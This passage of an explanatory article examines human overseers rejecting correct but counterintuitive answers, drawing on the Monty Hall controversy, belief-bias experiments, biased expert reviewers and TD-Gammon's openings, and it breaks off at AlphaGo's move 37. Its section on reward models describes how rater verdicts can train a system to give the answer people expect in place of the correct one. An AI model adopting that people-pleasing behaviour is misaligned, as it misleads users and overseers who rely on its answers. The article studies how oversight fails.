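# When human overseers reject correct but counterintuitive conclusions from more capable AI systems

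## What does it mean to reject a correct but counterintuitive conclusion?

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, called overseers, to judge the systems' answers. An overseer scores an answer or picks the better of two, and the company uses these judgements to change the system's behaviour or to decide whether to act on its output. Overseers sometimes approve wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. A mistaken rejection is especially hard to notice when the correct answer looks absurd, because the overseer feels no doubt about rejecting it. If a company then trains the system on such rejections, the system can learn to give the answer people expect instead of the correct one.

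People made this mistake long before they had AI systems to judge. One well-documented case involves the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle named after the host of the American television game show *Let's Make a Deal*.

### The Monty Hall problem

A contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, say door 3, and reveals a goat. He then offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Should the contestant switch?

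The accepted answer to the Monty Hall problem is that switching wins with probability 2/3. Most people answer that switching makes no difference, reasoning that two doors remain and the car is behind one of them, so each has a chance of 1/2. *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) spells out the premises that the accepted answer depends on. The car is equally likely to be behind any of the three doors. Whatever the contestant picks first, the host must open a different door that hides a goat and then offer the switch. If both of the other doors hide goats, he chooses between them at random.

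With the contestant on door 1, there are three equally likely cases:

| Car is behind | Host opens | Sticking | Switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3, at random | wins | loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | loses | wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | loses | wins |

Switching wins in two cases out of three. The table includes games in which the host opens door 2, but this contestant has seen him open door 3. Counting only the games in which he opens door 3 gives the same probability. The chance that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The chance that the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The second chance is twice the first, so once door 3 is open, the car has a 2/3 chance of being behind door 2 and a 1/3 chance of being behind door 1.

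Fallis and Lewis explain in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the popular answer is wrong because people use the open door only to rule out one possibility. They overlook that the host was twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1, so the open door is also evidence about the two closed doors.

### Ten thousand letters

The columnist Marilyn vos Savant, whom *Parade* magazine billed as having a record IQ, printed the puzzle there in September 1990 and answered that the contestant should switch. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), in the *New York Times*, reported her estimate that she had received 10,000 letters, the great majority against her, and that close to 1,000 of the critical ones were signed by people with PhDs. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner) quotes a tally from one of her later columns, in which 92% of the letters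 from the general public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her.

People who write to a magazine to complain are not a fair sample of its readers, so these percentages probably overstate the disagreement, but the disagreement is real. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) cites research across cultures in which 79% to 87% of people stuck with their first door, and says that most people think the two remaining doors are equally good.

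The letters were confident and often rude. *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) reprinted a selection. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, asked vos Savant to confess her error for the sake of the public's mathematical skills. Everett Harman of the US Army Research Institute pointed to the number of PhDs who disagreed with her and wrote that the country would be in "very serious trouble" if they were all wrong. Harman's argument would have had some force if the PhDs had made their mistakes independently. But nearly all of them had the same intuition about two closed doors, and asking more people does not remove a systematic error, which many of them share.

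An earlier quarrel of this kind followed the statistician Steve Selvin's publication of the puzzle in *The American Statistician* in February 1975. His follow-up letter that August, *On the Mony Hall Problem* (1975), mentions several correspondents who called his answer incorrect.

Vos Savant tried one explanation after another. She asked readers to imagine a million doors, with the host opening all but the contestant's and one other. In December 1990 she printed a grid of all possible outcomes, in effect the table above. The readers whose letters she published the following February were as confident as the earlier writers. In that column she asked mathematics teachers to have their classes play the game 400 times, sticking half the time and switching the other half.

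This worked much better. According to Tierney, tens of thousands of students ran experiments of this kind and found that switching wins more often. Hall played the game with the reporter at his dining table, using a car key for the car and a packet of raisins for one of the goats. Sticking won four cars in ten rounds, and switching won eight in ten. Twenty rounds are too few to prove much, but the results agree with the calculation. Many of the academic critics eventually accepted the answer too. Most of them never wrote to say so, but Sachs did, and described the affair as an intense professional embarrassment.

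Paul Erdős, one of the best-known mathematicians of the twentieth century, at first rejected the correct answer. Vazsonyi (1999), in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, recalls telling him the puzzle and its answer in 1995. Erdős said the answer was impossible. Vazsonyi drew a decision tree, a diagram that follows every choice and chance event to its outcome, but it didn't change Erdős's mind. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and demanded the reason for switching. Vazsonyi had no reason beyond the tree, so he simulated the game 100,000 times on his computer. The contestant who stuck with the first door lost in about two thirds of the runs. Erdős reluctantly accepted the answer but complained that he still didn't see why it was true. A few days later he telephoned to say that another mathematician, Ron Graham, had explained it and that he now understood, but when he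 passed the explanation on, Vazsonyi couldn't follow it.

Evidently, a person can accept that an answer is right days before finding it credible. Vazsonyi had gone through something similar when he worked out the answer of 2/3 on his own, checked it on paper, and still thought it made no sense.

### Valid, true and believable

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A conclusion is believable to someone who thought it likely before seeing any argument for it, and counterintuitive to someone who thought it unlikely. In the standard Monty Hall problem, the conclusion that switching doors wins 2/3 of the time follows from the premises, is true, and is counterintuitive to most people. With small changes to the host's behaviour, a conclusion can have some of these properties without the others.

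Let *a* be the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, and *b* the chance that he opens it when the car is behind door 2. If the car is equally likely to be behind any of the three doors, a contestant who picked door 1 and sees a goat behind door 3 wins by switching with probability *b* / (*a* + *b*). This simplifies a formula from Mueser and Granberg.

| How the host behaves | *a* | *b* | Switching wins |
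| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must reveal a goat, chooses at random if he can | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Must reveal a goat, always opens the lowest-numbered door he can | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slips and knocks open one of the other two doors by accident | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the first pick was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a game that Hall played. After the twenty rounds at his table, he reread vos Savant's column, noticed that nothing in it required him to offer a switch, and began to offer one only when the reporter had picked the car. The reporter kept switching and kept losing. The derivation of 2/3 was still valid, but one of its premises was now false, and so was its conclusion. Weiner raised this objection against vos Savant, accepting her mathematics but disputing her unstated assumption about the host. She conceded the ambiguity but said that her critics had rarely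 raised it and that she would not have minded if they had.

A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it is bad. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, discusses the popular argument that the first pick still has a 1/3 chance of being right because the host was always going to reveal a goat behind another door, so the remaining door has a 2/3 chance. Rosenthal calls this argument shaky, and the second row of the table shows why. In that case too, the host was always going to reveal a goat, but once he opens door 3, the car is certain to be behind door 2. The argument gives the correct long-run success rate for someone who always switches, but it fails as an inference from the particular door that the host opened. Fallis and Lewis list more than two dozen published explanations of the puzzle that they consider faulty in similar ways. Vos Savant's own first explanation,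 as Posner summarises it, was close to this argument, so a reader could have rightly faulted it and still been wrong to reject her answer.

Crossing validity with believability gives four combinations, and the puzzle supplies an example of each:

| | Believable conclusion | Counterintuitive conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Valid argument** | The host slipped and could as easily have revealed the car, so the two doors are equally good. | The host had to reveal a goat and chose at random if he could, so switching wins 2/3 of the time. |
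| **Invalid argument** | The host had to reveal a goat and two doors remain, so they are equally good. | The host slipped, but the first door began with a chance of 1/3, so switching wins 2/3 of the time. |

Someone who judges these arguments only by their conclusions will accept the left column and reject the right one. This gives the correct verdict in two of the four cells (top left and bottom right), so such a judge can look competent for a long time. They make errors only where logic and belief disagree. Psychologists have measured this tendency to judge arguments by their conclusions, which they call belief bias.

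An overseer makes a false rejection by rejecting a correct conclusion, and a false acceptance by accepting a wrong one. Both terms depend on whether the conclusion is true, which the four cells leave out. If the premises are true, as in the examples, the typical false rejection is in the top right cell (rejecting the answer 2/3) and the typical false acceptance is in the bottom left (accepting the answer 1/2 when the host had to reveal a goat). But false rejections also occur when an overseer rejects a correct answer along with a bad argument for it, and false acceptances also occur when an overseer follows a valid argument from a false premise, as the reporter did at Hall's table.

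Whether a conclusion seems counterintuitive also depends on who is judging it and when. Hall had watched thousands of contestants and knew that the odds on their first door had not improved. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that he could no longer remember his first reaction because he had known the puzzle for so many years. Sachs and Erdős each first thought the answer absurd and later concluded it was correct. Fallis and Lewis note that the vast majority of mathematicians and philosophers now accept it. An overseer who wrongly rejects a conclusion today may therefore find the error obvious next year.

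### How verdicts become a training signal

Wrongly rejecting vos Savant's answer to the Monty Hall problem caused little more than embarrassment, because she kept giving the same answer. But when overseers judge an AI system's answers during training, their verdicts change what it does next.

A common training procedure has three stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Second, because people are slow and expensive, developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a score, and developers adjust it until the differences between scores match the observed choices. In the usual formula, if answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Third, in reinforcement learning, the system produces many answers, the reward model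 scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores, or the human verdicts behind them, are the training signal.

Suppose that a developer had put the Monty Hall problem to raters who split as vos Savant's letters from the public did, with 92% choosing "it makes no difference" and 8% choosing "switch". A reward model that matched this split exactly would score the wrong answer about 2.4 points above the right one. If the raters split as the university letters did, with 65% choosing the wrong answer, the gap would shrink to about 0.6 points but still favour that answer. Adding ten times as many raters with the same intuition would only make the developer more confident in the gap. Reinforcement learning would then push the system towards the answer that most overseers expect, whether or not it is correct. Because each preference is a single choice,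 it also doesn't record whether the rater objected to a premise, a step in the argument or just the answer.

The problem gets worse when the system is more capable than the overseer, meaning it is right more often on the questions at hand. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the system and the overseer make their mistakes independently. If both are right 70% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the system improves to 95% while the overseer stays at 70%, the system is right in about 89% of their disagreements. An overseer who rejected every answer that differed from their own would be wrong in the same share of rejections. These disagreements matter because a more capable system adds little when it gives an answer the overseer would have given anyway.

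In vos Savant's case, doubters could at least settle the matter with three playing cards and an hour. Many of the questions people would like to ask a more capable system have no such easy test, and an overseer who finds the answer absurd may have only the system's own argument to weigh against that impression.

The 89% figure also depends on the system giving the answer it has most reason to think correct. Hall, too, knew more than the reporter. In one of the later rounds, he knew that the car was behind the first door, so he offered the reporter up to $5,000 in cash not to switch, in order to make switching look attractive. Mueser and Granberg suggest that people may stick with their first door partly because the puzzle resembles a contest with a well-informed opponent, against whom refusing to switch can be sensible.

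## How often do people reject valid arguments because they disbelieve the conclusion?

In six experiments published between 1983 and 2017, participants rejected 25% to 54% of valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved. They also rejected 8% to 28% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, so disbelief caused only some of the rejections in the first group.

All six experiments used syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises relate three categories and a conclusion links two of them. Syllogisms are artificial, but they suit this question well because logic determines which ones are valid, and an experimenter can make a conclusion sound obvious or absurd by changing the words while keeping the form.

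### The cigarettes syllogism

The standard design comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. One of their arguments was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The conclusion follows, because if some cigarettes are inexpensive and nothing inexpensive is addictive, then the inexpensive cigarettes are not addictive. But it is hard to believe: a separate group of raters gave it an average of 2.81 on a scale from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable).

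Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid and changes the conclusion to "some addictive things are not cigarettes", which the raters scored at 6.25. Combining that believable conclusion with the original premises makes an invalid argument, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Swapping the terms in this invalid argument gives the remaining combination, an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion.

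In Experiment 1, each of 24 students judged four arguments, one of each kind and each on a different topic. Evans and colleagues embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like current affairs articles, and asked whether the conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. They then repeated the experiment with variations. The table gives the percentage of arguments that participants accepted as valid.

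| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Across three experiments, participants rejected 54%, 38% and 47% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 8%, 14% and 9% of the valid arguments with believable ones. Logic did affect their answers, since they accepted more valid than invalid arguments in every experiment. But when logic and belief conflicted, they answered correctly only 27%, 48% and 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

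Experiment 2 tested whether the prose passages distracted people from the premises, and whether asking people to explain their answers changed how they reasoned. It compared four groups of 16. One group saw only the premises. The others read the passage and either explained their answers afterwards, thought aloud while working, or said nothing. The groups did not differ significantly, although with so few people, only a large difference would have shown up.

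Students probably didn't reject valid arguments only because they thought they should say whether the conclusion was true. In Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues told participants to use only the information in the passage and to answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and they repeated the second instruction at the end. Participants still rejected nearly half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Barston (1986), in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*, gave extended instruction on what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and that didn't remove the effect of belief either.

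These rejections are errors of logic, but they are not false rejections of a correct answer. Cigarettes are addictive, so someone who read this argument in a newspaper would be right to dismiss its conclusion. The students were wrong only because they had been asked to assume the premises were true. Syllogism experiments measure how much disbelief interferes with judging an argument, and that interference produces false rejections when the disbelieved conclusion is true.

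### What people mentioned when they explained their answers

Evans and colleagues recorded the explanations and scored whether each one referred to both premises. Among people who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 68% mentioned both premises, compared with 19% of people who rejected one. Those who rejected one more often brought in irrelevant information, such as facts from outside the argument (63% against 26%).

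People's explanations might be rationalisations, so they don't establish that people go wrong because they don't look at the premises. Someone who has already rejected a strange conclusion can cite everything they know about smoking, whereas those who have accepted it have little to cite except the premises.

The order in which people mentioned things gives some help here. For participants who thought aloud, Evans and colleagues noted whether they started from the premises or from the conclusion. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the rejection rates were:

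| What the participant talked about | Rejected the argument |
| --- | --- |
| The conclusion only | 70% |
| The conclusion, then a premise | 48% |
| A premise, then the conclusion | 30% |

Evans and colleagues conclude that the explanations partly reflect real reasoning and partly rationalise a decision already made. Even people who worked forward from the premises rejected 30% of these valid arguments, so attention to the premises seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

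In Experiment 3, how a participant judged one valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion barely helped predict how they would judge another. Each participant judged two such arguments, which differed in topic and in the layout of the premises. Of the 16 people who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that same argument, 8 accepted the other. The rejections therefore did not come from a fixed group of poor reasoners.

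### Why did validity matter more when people disbelieved the conclusion?

In Experiment 1, participants accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. In Experiment 2, the gap was 20 points for believable conclusions and 49 for unbelievable ones. In Experiment 3, it was 24 and 47. Psychologists call this larger gap for unbelievable conclusions an interaction between logic and belief, and they have proposed several explanations for it.

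**Selective scrutiny** can't fully explain how people judge syllogisms. On this account, people look at the conclusion first, accept the argument without checking if they believe it, and examine the logic only if they don't. Validity should then make no difference when the conclusion is believable, but it did in Experiments 2 and 3. Edwards and Smith (1996) did find something similar with arguments on ordinary topics, where people spent more effort on the arguments that clashed with their beliefs.

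According to the **misinterpreted necessity** explanation, people reason first and use belief only when the logic leaves the matter open. The premises of the invalid cigarettes argument neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Someone who doesn't understand that a conclusion must follow necessarily, not just possibly, may accept this one because it is true. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) tested this by limiting the invalid arguments to ones whose premises contradict their conclusions. The interaction disappeared, as it should if misinterpreted necessity is the cause. But this explanation does not easily explain why people reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, since those conclusions do follow necessarily.

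In the **mental models** account, people imagine a situation that fits the premises and check whether the conclusion holds in it. If it holds and they believe it, they stop. If they disbelieve it, they look for another situation that fits the premises but makes the conclusion false. Newstead and colleagues ran three further experiments and concluded that this account fitted better than misinterpreted necessity. It too needs an extra assumption to explain why people reject valid arguments, since no situation can make the premises of a valid argument true and its conclusion false.

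*Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 1997) proposes that people try to reason, but go by belief when they lose track of the several possible situations they must hold in memory and feel unsure. In the study, 60 students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. They were slightly more confident about valid arguments (4.24 on average) than invalid ones (4.01), and belief had a larger effect on the invalid ones. The difference in confidence is small to base a theory on. *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 2000) provides some more direct support, since people with high and low spatial memory showed different patterns of belief bias, as the theory predicts.

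Using each explanation to predict what happens when an argument is too hard for the judge to check requires extrapolation, since the experiments used three-line arguments.

| Explanation | Believable conclusion, argument too hard | Unbelievable conclusion, argument too hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective scrutiny | The judge accepts without checking. | The judge tries to check and fails. The theory doesn't settle the verdict. |
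| Misinterpreted necessity | The judge sees that the conclusion could be true, and accepts. | The judge can't see that the conclusion must be true, and rejects. |
| Mental models | The judge accepts after imagining one situation that fits. | The judge looks for a counterexample and may give up before ruling one out. |
| Memory load | The judge feels unsure and accepts. | The judge feels unsure and rejects. |

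All four explanations predict that the judge will accept the believable conclusion, but they differ over the unbelievable one. Memory load makes the most pessimistic prediction, that the judge will be no more likely to accept the better argument than the worse one. Selective scrutiny and mental models imply that the judge will at least make an effort, which could lead to a correct acceptance if someone made the argument easier to follow.

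### Does belief bias come from rejecting or from accepting?

Comparing believable with unbelievable conclusions can't show which of the two departs from normal. For that, an experiment needs conclusions that people neither believe nor disbelieve. Quayle and Ball included some in their 1997 experiment, such as "some artists are not beekeepers", alongside conclusions that were false by definition, such as "some kings are not men". These are the percentages of arguments their 60 students accepted:

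| | Believable | Neutral | Unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 72 | 80 | 63 |
| Invalid | 65 | 58 | 32 |

Students accepted unbelievable conclusions significantly less often than neutral ones, while their acceptance of believable and neutral conclusions did not differ significantly. Quayle and Ball infer that belief bias is mainly a tendency to reject what people disbelieve, though they are cautious because half of the inference rests on a null result. They cite two earlier experiments by Evans and Pollard that also suggested this. *Necessity, possibility and belief* (Evans, Handley and Harper, 2001) also found a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions on every kind of syllogism tested, even when people were asked only whether the conclusion was possible given the premises. However, it also found significantly increased acceptance of believable conclusions, so the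 bias affects both acceptance and rejection, though the effect on rejection appears larger.

The neutral column also gives a fairer estimate of how often disbelief leads people to reject valid arguments. Students rejected 20% of valid arguments when they had no opinion about the conclusion and 37% when they disbelieved it, a difference of 17 percentage points. Disbelief also led them to correctly reject 26 points more of the invalid arguments. If a judge responded the same way, whether disbelief helped or hurt overall would depend on how many valid and invalid arguments the judge saw.

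### Worse reasoning, or a stricter threshold?

Evans and colleagues measured reasoning by taking the percentage of valid arguments that people accepted and subtracting the percentage of invalid arguments they accepted. On that measure, people reason better when they disbelieve the conclusion than when they believe it. Most of the theories above were proposed to explain this difference, which may not be real.

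Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing yes-or-no judgements, shows why. Suppose that arguments vary in how strong they feel to a judge, with valid ones feeling stronger on average, and that the judge accepts any argument that feels stronger than some threshold. The acceptance rates then depend separately on how far apart valid and invalid arguments feel in strength, which is the judge's ability to tell them apart, and on where the judge puts the threshold, which psychologists call response bias.

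Suppose there is a judge for whom the perceived strengths of valid and invalid arguments form two bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. With a lenient threshold, this judge might accept 95% of valid arguments and 74% of invalid ones, a gap of 21 points. With a stricter threshold, the same judge would accept 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points, despite being no better at logic. If people reason equally well about conclusions they disbelieve but set a stricter threshold for them, the wider gap will make them look like better reasoners.

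Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, had already tried to separate reasoning from response bias. They used a different model, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. They applied it to 22 earlier studies and concluded that the acceptance rates contained too little information to choose between the rival theories.

Asking people how confident they are gives more information, because it shows how they would answer at several different thresholds. For example, "valid, but I'm guessing" reflects a lower threshold than "valid, certainly". *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017) describes a 2010 study by Dube, Rotello and Heit that used confidence ratings. They found that people could tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believed the conclusion, but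 were more willing to say "valid" when they believed it.

Klauer and Kellen disagreed in a reply the following year. Among other objections, they pointed out that the same data would result if a believable conclusion made every argument feel stronger, valid or invalid, while the threshold did not change. The two accounts are hard to distinguish using the data, but they suggest different remedies. Judges who are applying a stricter threshold could be told to relax it, whereas those to whom the argument feels weaker may not notice that anything needs correcting.

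Stephens and colleagues tried to settle this with two experiments. In one, 38 students judged believable and unbelievable conclusions mixed together. In the other, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. Their reasoning was that if belief changes how strong arguments feel, each group should adjust its threshold to the arguments it sees, and the bias should vanish when nobody sees both kinds. It didn't vanish:

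| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same people judged both kinds | 83 | 71 | 56 | 37 |
| Different people judged each kind | 82 | 75 | 58 | 34 |

Stephens and colleagues therefore favour the threshold account, and they published a fuller version in 2019 as *Belief bias is response bias*. Their argument is good but not conclusive, because it assumes that people adjust their threshold to the arguments in front of them. All the students had first practised on the same four abstract problems, and they might have carried over a common threshold from those.

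Disbelief lowered acceptance of valid arguments by only 12 and 7 percentage points in the study by Stephens and colleagues, compared with 46, 24 and 38 in the 1983 experiments. Stephens and colleagues had put a nonsense word into the premises (one of their arguments begins "No drinks are krabbers") so that no premise would sound false. A student in the 1983 experiments could easily have doubted the premise that no addictive things are inexpensive. Some of the 1983 rejections may therefore have come from disbelief in a premise, although Evans and colleagues argued that this was not the main cause.

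Across 22 studies in which a total of 993 people rated their confidence, people could on average tell valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not they believed the conclusion. This supports Dube, Rotello and Heit on reasoning ability, but individuals differed. In one of the studies, the 111 participants who had solved at least one of three trick questions that reward a second look were clearly better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they disbelieved the conclusion. The 71 who had solved none showed no such advantage. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (2014) describes a similar result, in which belief affected accuracy as well as the threshold when people with higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms. So disbelief probably does prompt some people to think harder if they have the ability and the time, but the stricter threshold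 for accepting unbelievable conclusions is much more general.

### Do experts do better?

Experts judging evidence in their own field show much the same bias as students judging syllogisms, even though the experts, unlike the students, have training and something at stake. The experts' job is also closer to an overseer's.

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one supporting each side. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and judged its methods to be better. After reading both studies, the two groups were further apart in their views than before.

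Later work has given more support to the first of these findings, that people mark down unwelcome evidence, than to the second, that reading it hardens their views. In four studies on controversial issues, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's beliefs substantially affected how they judged the essays they read. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes: Is Polarization the Norm?*, found that people do actually move to a more extreme position, but infrequently.

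None of this required expertise, but Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested experts. He sent a manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned a review. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it. Critics of behaviourism thought it did, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney varied the results. Some reviewers read that rewards had helped, while others saw the same graph with its labels swapped, so that rewards had done harm. A third group received no results.

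| Average rating (0 to 6) | Results the reviewer would like | No results | Results the reviewer would dislike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Reviewers scored identical methods almost two points lower when the results were unwelcome. Reviewers who saw welcome results did not recommend publication more strongly than those who saw no results. Only unwelcome results changed the recommendations, which matches what Quayle and Ball found with neutral syllogisms. The groups were small (12 to 14 reviewers each) and reviewers within a group disagreed a lot, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

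A typing error in Mahoney's experiment provided an accidental test of selective scrutiny among professional reviewers. The manuscript divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the 14 reviewers who saw unwelcome results, 10 pointed this out, compared with 3 of the 12 who saw welcome results. Disbelief can therefore lead reviewers to real faults that they would miss in work they agree with. But an overseer who checks only surprising answers will find errors only in those answers, which will make them look worse than they are.

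Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) reported that scientists rated research reports more highly when the findings agreed with what they already believed, though he added that some of this could be defended on Bayesian grounds. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) gave undergraduates and psychologists made-up results that varied in design and strength. Belief in the hypothesis swayed the psychologists even more than the undergraduates. Training still helped, because only the graduate students and faculty noticed when experimental results were weak. A recent study by Deans-Browne and Singmann, described in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, found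 that people's ratings of everyday political arguments depended on their own opinions, although they also gave credit for evidence.

Doebel and Hassani found more bias in experts than in students, possibly just because psychologists have stronger opinions about psychology. An undergraduate with no view on a hypothesis has no prior belief that could bias their judgment.

### When is it reasonable to let belief in?

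This section has so far counted every departure from logic as a mistake. Some psychologists think this standard is too strict, because people outside a laboratory don't have to assume that the premises are true.

A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Someone who is 95% sure that all cigarettes are addictive must give the conclusion of the cigarettes syllogism, that some cigarettes are not addictive, a 95% chance of being false. Their doubts about the two premises must therefore add up to at least 95%. If they are certain that some cigarettes are inexpensive, they can give the premise that no addictive things are inexpensive at most a 5% chance of being true. They can consistently agree that the argument is valid and reject its conclusion,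 because they have inferred that a premise is probably false.

Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, tested whether people reason consistently in this sense, using arguments built on "if" statements. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will rain, and a 90% chance that the match will be cancelled if it does. To be consistent, you must then put the chance of a cancellation between 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and 92%. The upper limit applies if the match is certain to be cancelled even without rain. If you doubt the premises more, the lower limit falls, and you can doubt the conclusion more while remaining consistent.

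For most of the arguments, people's answers fell within the limits more often than expected by chance, whether or not the premises were believable. On this view, much of what looks like a conflict between logic and belief is ordinary reasoning from premises that people doubt. Some doubt about arguments with unbelievable premises was justified, but when people's answers fell outside the limits, it was most often because they doubted these arguments too much.

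This defence applies only to people who doubt a premise, not to those who accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, as most of vos Savant's critics did.

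## How do people respond when a better machine gives an answer they disbelieve?

People tend to accept a machine's surprising answer once they can test it without relying on their own intuition. Without such a test, they reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people answer hard questions with help from an AI system. The participants were wrong on about 18% of the questions the system got right, and on more than 60% of those it got wrong.

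The students in the syllogism experiments knew nothing about the source of the arguments they judged, but an overseer usually knows something about a machine's record. A good record is a reason to accept an answer that would otherwise seem absurd. Board games show how this works over several years, because a game eventually has a winner.

### Backgammon players give up the slot

In backgammon, players race their checkers around a board in opposite directions by rolling two dice. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it, sending it back to the far end of the board. For about 30 years, nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, leaves a checker alone where the opponent is likely to hit it, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position.

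*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program, TD-Gammon, that instead used the 1 in these rolls to split its two rearmost checkers, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an article that included the program's analysis of the two moves, in which slotting came out worse. A few top players tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

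The analysis in Robertie's article was a rollout, in which a computer plays out the position after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides in these games, so a flaw in its play could have favoured its own choice of move. Tesauro raises this worry but thinks it minor in practice, because players had already found rollouts mostly reliable even when a much weaker program ran them. The tournament results were more independent evidence because people played those games, but the players who first try a new opening may also be better than average.

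Experts also accepted some of TD-Gammon's moves that no tournament was likely to test. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an enemy checker and the other two to bring a pair of checkers from his 11 point to his 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose the same hit but then moved two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts had reason to reject this, because they thought the 21 point was a better defensive position than the 17 point, and the 7 point a better place to block the opponent than the 11 point. A rollout put TD-Gammon's move ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, where an ordinary win is worth one point. By then experts trusted rollouts enough to accept a result that contradicted their judgment of a single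 position, and according to Tesauro, most accepted this one and began to value the 17 point more highly.

TD-Gammon changed the experts' openings before it was the better player overall. In 1991 its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. It made most of its mistakes in endgame technique, where people could calculate the right move, and was strongest in positions that call for judgement. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, analysed dozens of its games and concluded that it judged such positions far better than he did. So whether a machine is more capable than its overseer can depend on the kind of question, and TD-Gammon's overall results alone would have been a poor reason to dismiss its openings.

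TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games. Both programs used the same hand-designed descriptions of a position, but TD-Gammon became a much stronger player. They also learned from different numbers of games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitating experts, but a program that learned to match the experts of the 1980s would have learned to slot.

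### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a position that looked wrong to the experts watching.

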